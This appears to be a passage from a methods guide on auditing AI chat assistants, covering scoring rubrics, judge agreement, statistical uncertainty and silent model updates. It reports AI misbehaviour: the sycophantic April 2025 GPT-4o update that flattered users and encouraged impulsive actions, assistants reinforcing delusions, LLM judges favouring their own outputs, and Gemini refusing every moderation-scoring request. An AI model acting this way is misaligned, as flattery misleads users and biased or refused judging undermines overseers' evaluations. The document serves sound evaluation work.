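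Without a log of which memories the assistant used, an auditor can find that one user got a worse answer than another but can't tell which memory was responsible. With the user's permission, the auditor can copy the suspected memory into one of two otherwise identical test accounts and check whether the difference returns.

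## Scoring answers and calculating uncertainty

Suppose an auditor has saved 1,000 replies to questions like the one about ibuprofen. To report that 10% were unsafe, the auditor has to define "unsafe", have every reply scored, and work out how far the true rate could be from 10%. The choice of scorer alone can change the result. In Lipphardt and colleagues' study, human annotators and Claude Haiku scored the same ChatGPT replies very differently.

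### Writing the rubric

A rubric sets out what scorers should look for and how to mark it. If scorers are only asked whether a reply is unsafe, each will apply their own standard. A better rubric lists things they can point to in the reply, such as a warning that ibuprofen can make some blood pressure tablets less effective, and specifies which omissions count as a failure. It also needs rules for awkward cases, such as when the assistant refuses to answer or only asks which tablets the man takes.

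Kirgis and colleagues' audit of conversations about delusions shows how much the definitions matter. GPT-5 and the two research assistants scored the same replies, and the table gives the correlations between their scores for some of the eight behaviours. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Behaviour | Between the two people | Between each person and GPT-5 |
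|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to help | 0.68 | 0.75 and 0.69 |
| Escalation | 0.45 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 0.37 | 0.56 and 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.21 | 0.38 and 0.42 |
| Harmful advice | 0.09 | 0.25 and 0.20 |
| All eight, scored individually | 0.41 | 0.51 and 0.50 |

A scorer can see whether a reply mentions a crisis line. But the definition of harmful advice, "potentially harmful advice or suggestions", only repeats the name, and the two scorers hardly agreed on it. Some of the disagreement was over which label to use, because when one scorer marked a passage as escalation or harmful advice, the other often marked it as delusion reinforcement. When Kirgis and colleagues added up the harmful behaviours and the helpful ones, the correlation between the two scorers rose to 0.52. They expect more training and fewer overlapping categories would raise it further.

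Both human scorers agreed more with GPT-5 than with each other, possibly because GPT-5 applied the rubric more consistently, with less random error. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 was right, because all three scorers could have made the same mistake.

Random disagreement between scorers about single replies matters less for an average over hundreds of replies, because the errors partly cancel. Kirgis and colleagues got the same main results whichever scorer they used. The scoring system can also introduce errors in one direction, which don't cancel. In their study, for example, scorers could mark the same behaviour several times in one reply, so longer replies had more chances to get a high score. An auditor who wants a failure rate should have each reply marked once, as a pass or a fail.

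### Hiding the source of a reply

Scorers should not know which assistant wrote a reply. In Kirgis and colleagues' app tests, the research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies while copying messages to and from the app, so they knew which assistant they were grading.

Model judges also react to such information. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate sets of 20 story ingredients that the same models had picked from a list of 200. The judges saw no generated text, so they had no writing style to recognise. In one experiment, each set was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. On a seven-point scale, sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 and sets labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, whichever model had picked them.

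Chae and colleagues found that, without labels, judges showed no overall preference for their own selections, after accounting for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between sets. This is a good reason to remove names. However, the experiment deliberately left out prose in a judge's own style, so it doesn't show that judges are neutral towards such prose. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that work in a similar way. Scoring a sample again with another company's model, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, shows whether such a preference affects the results.

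The auditor removes product names, gives each reply a code, and puts the replies from all assistants, access routes and dates in one random order. Reducing replies to plain text, as Wang and colleagues did, removes another clue to the source, but the auditor should keep any formatting that the rubric covers.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest check on a scorer is the share of replies on which it agrees with a person. That share can be high by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

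κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. To get p_e, the auditor multiplies the two scorers' shares for each category and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Lipphardt and colleagues asked whether the app's and the API's replies conveyed similar information. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on 80% of the Gemini pairs (kappa 0.30) and 67% of the ChatGPT pairs (kappa 0.04). Given these kappas, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 72% and 66%, so on the ChatGPT pairs GPT-4o did hardly better than random answers in the same proportions.

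Kappa between the humans and the two model judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 on which reply was more moderated, which is slight (up to 0.20) to fair (0.21 to 0.40) agreement on a common scale. On similarity, the two model judges agreed with each other much more than with the humans, with kappas of 0.85 for Gemini and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that either of them scores as people would.

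The two annotators discussed each case and scored it together, so the study doesn't measure how often two people scoring separately would agree. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the judges were poor or the question was vague.

Kappa has a weakness too, because a single number can't show where the scorers disagree. Suppose two scorers read 1,000 replies, both flag the same 30 as failures, and each flags another 20 alone. They agree on 96% of replies, and kappa is 0.58, but they agree on only 30 of the 70 replies that either of them flagged. Publishing the four counts (both flagged, only the first, only the second, neither) lets readers see this.

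### Biases of model judges

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested how irrelevant details affect judges from 2024 and 2026. Each judge compared two answers, one known to be better. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. They also sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat, to separate the effect of the detail from the judge's ordinary inconsistency.

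Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. For the five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most 6. The 2026 judges reacted no less strongly than the older ones to emotional tone and to invented citations. Marking an answer down for invented citations may have been good judgement. Rewriting the answers in an emotional tone may also have made them less clear, so tone alone might not explain the effect.

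Length is harder to deal with because an auditor can't hide it. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five judges from 2026 penalised padding, even when the padded answer was better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. In Lipphardt and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long in the app as through the API, so a judge's reaction to length could easily be mistaken for a difference in moderation. Comparing only replies of similar length would help rule this out.

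Using several judges reduces random error, but not a bias they share. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. These models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts as the ordinary judges did, with a correlation of 0.95. Using one as a cheap second judge would therefore miss many of the first judge's errors.

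Apart from the ratings of wordiness, these tests compared two answers. Many audits instead have a judge score one reply at a time, so the exact figures may not carry over. Judges can also refuse to score a reply. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as a third judge, but it blocked every request to assess moderation. An auditor should count unscored replies separately, because a judge is most likely to refuse the worst ones.

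### Correcting a judge's rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% sounds accurate. But if the true failure rate is 2%, it flags

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

of replies, more than three times the true rate. Most of the flagged replies are acceptable ones, simply because there are so many of them.

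Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which turns 6.7% back into 2%. People score a sample of replies to estimate the sensitivity and specificity, and the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both estimates.

If people score a random sample of the audit's own replies, a simpler correction called prediction-powered inference also works. It uses the same calculation as combining API and app tests, with the judge's scores in place of the API results and human scores in place of the app results.

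The gain from adding a judge can be small. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, the same judge scores 1,000 replies, and people score 200 of them. The 200 human scores alone give a standard error of 2.1 points, and combining them with the judge's scores reduces it to about 1.7. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for their method to beat using the same human effort to score answers directly, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

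Reusing an old human-scored sample is riskier. The simpler correction gives wrong results if the failure rate in the sample differs from the rate in the audit. Lee and colleagues' formula allows for that difference, but it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small samples make corrected rates unstable, and that using one set of error rates for several models can distort comparisons between them. For example, a judge that scores long replies too low will make different errors on a wordy assistant and a terse one. Each assistant therefore needs its own human-scored sample.

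The sample also has to include replies that the judge passed. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 of their automatic scores by hand and agreed with 98.7% of them, but for eight of their nine benchmarks they checked only answers that the software had marked wrong or couldn't read. Their check is good evidence that the software rarely marked right answers wrong, but little evidence about how often it marked wrong answers right. In a safety audit, that second kind of error would be a missed failure.

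A correction can only make the judge's rate match the human scorers' rate. If two people's scores for harmful advice have a correlation of 0.09, the auditor has no agreed standard to correct towards and should rewrite the rubric first.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

The standard errors above assume that each of the 1,000 replies answered a different prompt. But auditors often use fewer prompts and send each one several times. Replies to the same prompt are not independent evidence, so the tenth reply to a prompt adds much less information than a reply to a new one.

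The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the replies to one prompt are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. At 0, a repeat is as informative as a new prompt, and at 1, every repeat gets the same score as the first. With r replies per prompt, the design effect is

1 + (r − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of replies by it gives the number of independent replies that would carry the same information. *GYROval* (2026) applies this formula, which comes from survey sampling, to tests of language models.

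If an auditor runs 100 prompts ten times each and the within-prompt correlation is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 replies give about as much information as 156 independent ones. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. An auditor who treated all 1,000 replies as independent would report a standard error of 0.95 points and a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

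For pass-or-fail scores, ρ is the same as Cohen's kappa between two runs, so it is easy to estimate from test-retest agreement. In Wang and colleagues' test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku passed 44.2% of the pairs of posts in the app, and two runs agreed 91.4% of the time. This gives a ρ of about 0.83, so the 500 results from five runs of 100 pairs carried as much information as about 116 independent results.

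The simplest remedy is to average the scores for each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Another is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole prompts with all their replies instead of single replies.

Paraphrases and translations of one request also belong in the same group when calculating the standard error. Miller gives the example of a maths test that asked 250 questions in each of ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

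Grouping works less well with few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues rightly calculated their intervals across 14 conversations instead of 280 replies, but they multiplied the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples. The usual multiplier for 14 conversations is 2.16, so the intervals should be about 10% wider.

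### Intervals for rare failures

The usual 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. If an auditor sees none, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the assistant could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the interval is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

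They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of independent trials and z is 1.96. For one failure in 100, the usual formula gives −1.0% to 3.0%, which includes impossible values. Wilson's gives 0.2% to 5.4%.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the 95% upper bound after 300 trials with no failures is about 1%.

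The upper bound on the failure rate assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 replies came from 30 prompts sent ten times each, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.6, they carry as much information as about 47 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%. That correlation can't be estimated from an audit with no failures, so it is safer to count only the 30 prompts, which gives a bound of about 10%. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, 300 independent passes give a bound of 1.25%.

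### Comparing several assistants

An auditor comparing two assistants should give both the same prompts and subtract their scores prompt by prompt. Hard prompts tend to be hard for both assistants, so the subtraction removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. Suppose each assistant's failure rate has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the assistants answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points. If they answered the same prompts and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2.4 points. A six-point gap would then be 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.8, making an uncertain result fairly clear without adding prompts.

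Mixed-effects models extend this idea to several sources of variation at once. Chae and colleagues used one to check whether judges favoured their own selections. It estimates how severe each judge is and how good each model's selections are, then tests whether judges rate their own selections higher than those estimates predict. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the gap alone doesn't show favouritism.

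An auditor can treat prompts, paraphrases, languages and scorers in the same way, even if they sent each prompt in only a few of the possible versions. Statistical models that do this also show how much of the variation comes from each source and which items are difficult, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a Bayesian version for results with several levels, such as repeats within questions and questions within topics.

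The standard error of a gap depends on what the auditor lets vary. For each assistant and benchmark, Wang and colleagues' model allows some questions to be harder than others, but it assumes that the gap between the app and the API is the same for every question. It gives Claude Haiku's 28-point gap on sycophancy a standard error of 1.8 points. That is reasonable for a claim about the 100 pairs of posts tested, but for a claim about other posts of the same kind, the published scores and agreement rates imply a standard error of at least 3.9 points. The 28-point gap is still clearly different from zero with this larger standard error, but some of the study's smaller gaps might not be.

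Making many comparisons creates another problem. Wang and colleagues tested 63 combinations of assistant and benchmark. If the app and the API had been identical, about three of the 63 would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance. Two corrections are common:

- **Holm's method** limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/63, the next with 0.05/62 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.
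- **The Benjamini–Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/63, and accepts everything up to that point.

In Wang and colleagues' data, 43 of the 63 p-values were below 0.05. Their Benjamini–Hochberg correction left 42 significant results, and Holm's method would have left 30. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for differences that someone will check later, while Holm's method is the safer choice when each result is an accusation against a named product. Either method works only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those left out of the report.

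### More prompts or more repeats

For a fixed number of replies, an auditor gets the most precise overall rate by sending each prompt once. But each new prompt takes work, because someone has to find it, remove personal details and check the wording. The next table assumes a failure rate of 10% and a within-prompt correlation of 0.6. The middle columns divide up 1,000 replies. The last two assume that preparing a prompt takes as much work as collecting and scoring ten replies, and that the total effort available is enough for 100 prompts with ten runs of each.

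| Runs per prompt | Prompts, if preparing them is free | Standard error | Prompts, if each costs ten replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 182 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1.2 points | 167 | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 333 | 1.4 points | 154 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 points | 133 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 points | 100 | 2.4 points |

The best number of runs is approximately

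√[(cost of a prompt / cost of a reply) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

which is 2.6 here. If ρ were 0.2, it would be 6.3, because each repeat would add more new information. Human scoring makes each reply more expensive and so favours fewer repeats. An auditor can estimate ρ beforehand by sending 100 or 200 prompts twice.

When the number of prompts is fixed, repeating each prompt can reduce the variance only so far. In an example from Miller, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, running each prompt twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times halves it. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts.

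Repeats are more useful for finding which prompts cause failures. If a prompt fails 30% of the time, two runs will show no failure 49% of the time, and ten runs will show none 3% of the time. An auditor can send every prompt twice, then send those that failed at least once another ten times. The extra runs show how often those prompts fail, but the auditor has to exclude these runs from the overall rate because they use prompts selected for failing.

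## How closed assistants change without notice

A confidence interval assumes that every reply came from the same assistant. But the provider may change the assistant during the audit, or between the end of the audit and its publication, and keep the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. This includes an unannounced change to a safety filter, even if the model itself stays the same, but not the release of a fully documented new model.

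### What can change behind one name

At least eight parts of an assistant can change while its name stays the same. The last column of the table applies to an auditor who tests a snapshot through the API.

| Part | How a change can alter replies | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training changes what the model tends to write | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
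| System prompt | New instructions change the tone or the level of caution | Mostly, because the auditor writes the instructions |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks more messages or replies | No |
| Routing | A different model answers | Mostly, though requests can still go astray |
| Tools | The assistant gains a tool, loses one or uses it differently | Partly; the auditor can switch tools off |
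| Web content | A search finds different pages | No |
| Numerical precision | Rounding changes which token the model picks | Only if the provider's promise covers it |
| Serving hardware and software | Rounding differs, or a fault corrupts replies | No |

Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding to change the assistant's behaviour. If a health website rewrites its page on ibuprofen, an assistant that searches the web may give different advice the next day, even though its maker has made no change to announce.

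Numerical precision is a less obvious cause. A company can store a model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation) to save memory and run the model faster. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, while a 4-bit number has 16. The rounding slightly shifts the score of every candidate token. Usually the same token still wins, but when two are nearly tied, the other may win, and the rest of the reply follows from it. Different chips can have a similar, usually smaller effect because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that host other firms' models, and only one, Together AI, stated the precision of each model it runs.

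Faults can also change how an assistant behaves. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's review of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into replies. An audit during that period would have measured what users were getting, but its results would have stopped applying once Anthropic fixed the faults.

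Routing can change the model within a single conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that its safety router chooses a model for each message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). An auditor could ask after every reply to learn which model wrote it, but these extra messages would make the conversation unlike an ordinary user's.

An auditor using the API can keep the weights fixed and control the instructions and tools, but the app usually offers no such control. Seven of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied run both a chatbot and an API, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

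Companies have practical reasons not to let app users pin a version. Old versions take up computing capacity, and someone who had pinned a faulty one would miss the fix. Neither reason applies to showing a version number beneath each reply, which would let users see that something had changed but not avoid the change.

Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its web interface, where they could record only the visible model name and the time. One day Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests, and the next day its version failed a test for safe encoding. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but the evidence is weak. If the model's code fails such a test 20% of the time, a pass followed by a failure will happen 16% of the time without any change, and with 25 prompts and seven models there were many chances for this to occur.

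### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. These were dated snapshots that developers could choose between, so the study shows how much two named versions can differ, but not that either one changed without notice. Chishti and colleagues wrongly cite it as an example of drift "without any version change".

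| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite, without that request | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers, with the request | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as sent | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes once surrounding text is removed | 52% | 70% |
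| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

The two rows on code come from the same replies to 50 programming problems. The June version put formatting marks around its code. Apps use these marks to display code in a box, but a program that tries to run the whole reply will fail. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 problems and the March version 26. Results would have dropped sharply for a developer whose software ran the replies directly, but improved for someone copying code from the box in an app.

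The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime, and reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that on such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores as well as one that can identify primes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

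Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on this balanced set, but the March version scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the composites in the range, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version apparently identified the easy composites and answered "prime" for the hard ones. The June version labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it hardly distinguished primes from composites.

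The decline in GPT-4's scores doesn't show that it had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when prompted well, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the fall on prime numbers shrinks from 33 points to 9, and the 48-point fall on happy numbers becomes a 5-point rise. The average reply about a prime number had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. Most of the decline therefore came from the June version answering immediately when told to show its working.

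To claim that the newer version had lost a capability, an auditor would have to try several other ways of getting it to write out its reasoning and find that it still did worse. An audit of default behaviour doesn't need this step, because a prompt that would have worked doesn't help someone who asked in the ordinary way and got a wrong answer. The auditor does need to score what the user would see, which means judging the code without the formatting marks.

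Averages can also hide how much has changed. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. As many as 8% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went the other way. For GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers to the opinion survey changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the 27% is very unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs.

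### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to ChatGPT itself is harder to study, because outsiders can't run the old and new versions side by side. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who put the same questions to GPT-4o every day that week would have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions and then the old model again. The name never changed, and during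 the release and the rollback different users had different versions.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

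OpenAI's checks before the release missed the update's sycophancy. Its standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Sycophancy affects users without malicious intent, so an outside audit with ordinary and leading questions could have found it.

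OpenAI didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, so the name had covered at least six versions in a year.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its account of the training. But the account is more believable because it embarrasses the company, and users had noticed the flattery themselves. A smaller change, or one that affected only rare conversations, might never have attracted enough complaints for the company to investigate.

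OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and its release notes have become more informative. For example, they record an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, after the January change to its system prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that the February update also reached the API, where the model kept the name gpt-5.2-chat-latest. OpenAI's note describes the new replies as "more measured and grounded in tone". An auditor can tell from this note when to repeat a test, but not which behaviours changed or by how much.

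### A reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues found that the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest appeared to reverse completely between August and early October 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. In simulated conversations with a user drifting into delusion, it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but far more helpful than harmful behaviour in early October. They conclude that what researchers test and what companies deploy can differ dramatically "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same".

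The model name gpt-5-chat-latest was an alias for whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using, so the snapshot could change at any time while the name stayed the same.

OpenAI probably did release a new snapshot. On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the 3 October version. Kirgis and colleagues were testing the same behaviour, and their results changed in the same direction. The update could account for most of the reversal if the alias switched to the new model when ChatGPT did and the October tests came afterwards.

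The comparison is also weaker because the two sets of conversations came from different projects. The August results were the original ones from Spiral-Bench, whose maker, Sam Paech, co-wrote the paper. Kirgis and colleagues selected the 14 opening messages that both projects had used and scored both sets of conversations with a dated GPT-5 snapshot, but other details of the procedure could have differed.

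GPT-4o's API results were roughly the same in August and October. A general difference in procedure, such as a more extreme simulated user, should have changed both models' scores. Something else may have affected only the GPT-5 conversations, but a change in GPT-5 itself is more likely.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. When people scored the October conversations, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about 2.6 to 1, a much smaller margin than in the GPT-5 judge's scores. No human scores exist for the August conversations.

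OpenAI's figures probably exaggerate the improvement too. The company built its test from cases that its existing models handled badly, and almost any new version would do better on those. Unacceptable replies fell by about 90% on the test but by an estimated 65% in real use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company also warns that later figures may not be comparable with these because it keeps revising its measurement tools.

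Other results changed slightly after the same update. The model's rate of invented answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, and its score on extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. These differences may be due to chance, but they show why an auditor should rerun the whole audit after an update, not only the part the company says it improved.

The reversal is therefore good evidence that behaviour can change greatly under the same API name, but it does little to show that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version. A developer whose software used the alias would have received the new model without changing any code.

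OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page now describes the alias as pointing to the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT", so it no longer tracks the app's current model. A newer alias, chat-latest, tracks that model, and OpenAI warns on its *Chat Latest* page that the snapshot will change regularly. The company's changelog lists one such change for 24 June 2026. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. An alias alone doesn't identify the model tested, so an audit report also has to give the date of every run.

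### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much outsiders can learn about such changes. Its 29 questions include whether developers can pin a version, whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour, and how much notice the company gives before retiring a model. Abraham and Bucknall applied the scorecard to nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

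One person answered the questions from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses, and recorded the passage that supported each score. Where a document had changed, archived copies showed its wording up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

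The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere got 22, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so its 62.9% of the available points is slightly above OpenAI's 62.2%. Gaps this small mean little when only one person did the scoring. The total also depends on the weights, since a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of a notice period, can earn up to three points and a yes-or-no question only one. The individual answers are more useful to an auditor:

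| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in its API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match a served response to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

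Most of the companies publish safety test results, but an outsider can't confirm that they describe the model now in use. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify whether OpenAI tested that snapshot.

The zero in the last row depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. The question in the scoring guide is whether an outsider can connect a model in the API to a particular published evaluation. Anthropic nearly meets that standard. Its model names refer to fixed snapshots, and according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it evaluated the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall's main argument rests on a stricter standard, which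 is proof that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response match those in the evaluation. No company offers that proof, and Anthropic's customers have to trust the company that the name in the response is accurate.

Replicate, a hosting company, already provides part of the solution. It identifies each version of a model by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files. If a single weight changes, so does the hash, and an auditor who recorded the hash can request the same version later. This is much better than a name that the company can reassign. But an auditor who receives only text can't calculate the hash of files on Replicate's server, and must still trust that Replicate runs the version it displays.

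The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often assistants change, so a company with a low score may rarely alter its models. Abraham and Bucknall also stress that a missing document isn't evidence of deception. But when a company scores low, its public records won't show whether the assistant changed during the audit, so the auditor will need the statistical tests in the next section.

### When a company retires a model

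Even a fully documented model eventually becomes unavailable. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT, but made no change to the API at that time. Kirgis and colleagues had used GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant for the app half of their study, and four months after their tests the app no longer offered either model to ordinary users. In the API half, the model name still worked but could point to a different snapshot.

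Later aliases are going the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* page marks gpt-5.2-chat-latest as deprecated, which means that developers should stop relying on it.

Sometimes another company keeps a model available after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. This gives an auditor more time to check a result, though conditions may differ because a host may use its own filters. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

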